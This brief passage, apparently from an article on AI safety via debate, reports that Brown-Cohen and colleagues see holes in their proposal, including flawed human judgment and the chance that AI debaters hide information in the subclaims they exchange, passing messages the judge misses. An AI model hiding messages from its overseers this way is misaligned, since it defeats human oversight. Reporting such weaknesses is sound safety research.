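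Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the sketch still has many holes, including systematic errors in human judgment and the possibility that debaters hide information in the subclaims they exchange. Even a debate that ends with the correct verdict could then carry a message that the judge doesn't notice.
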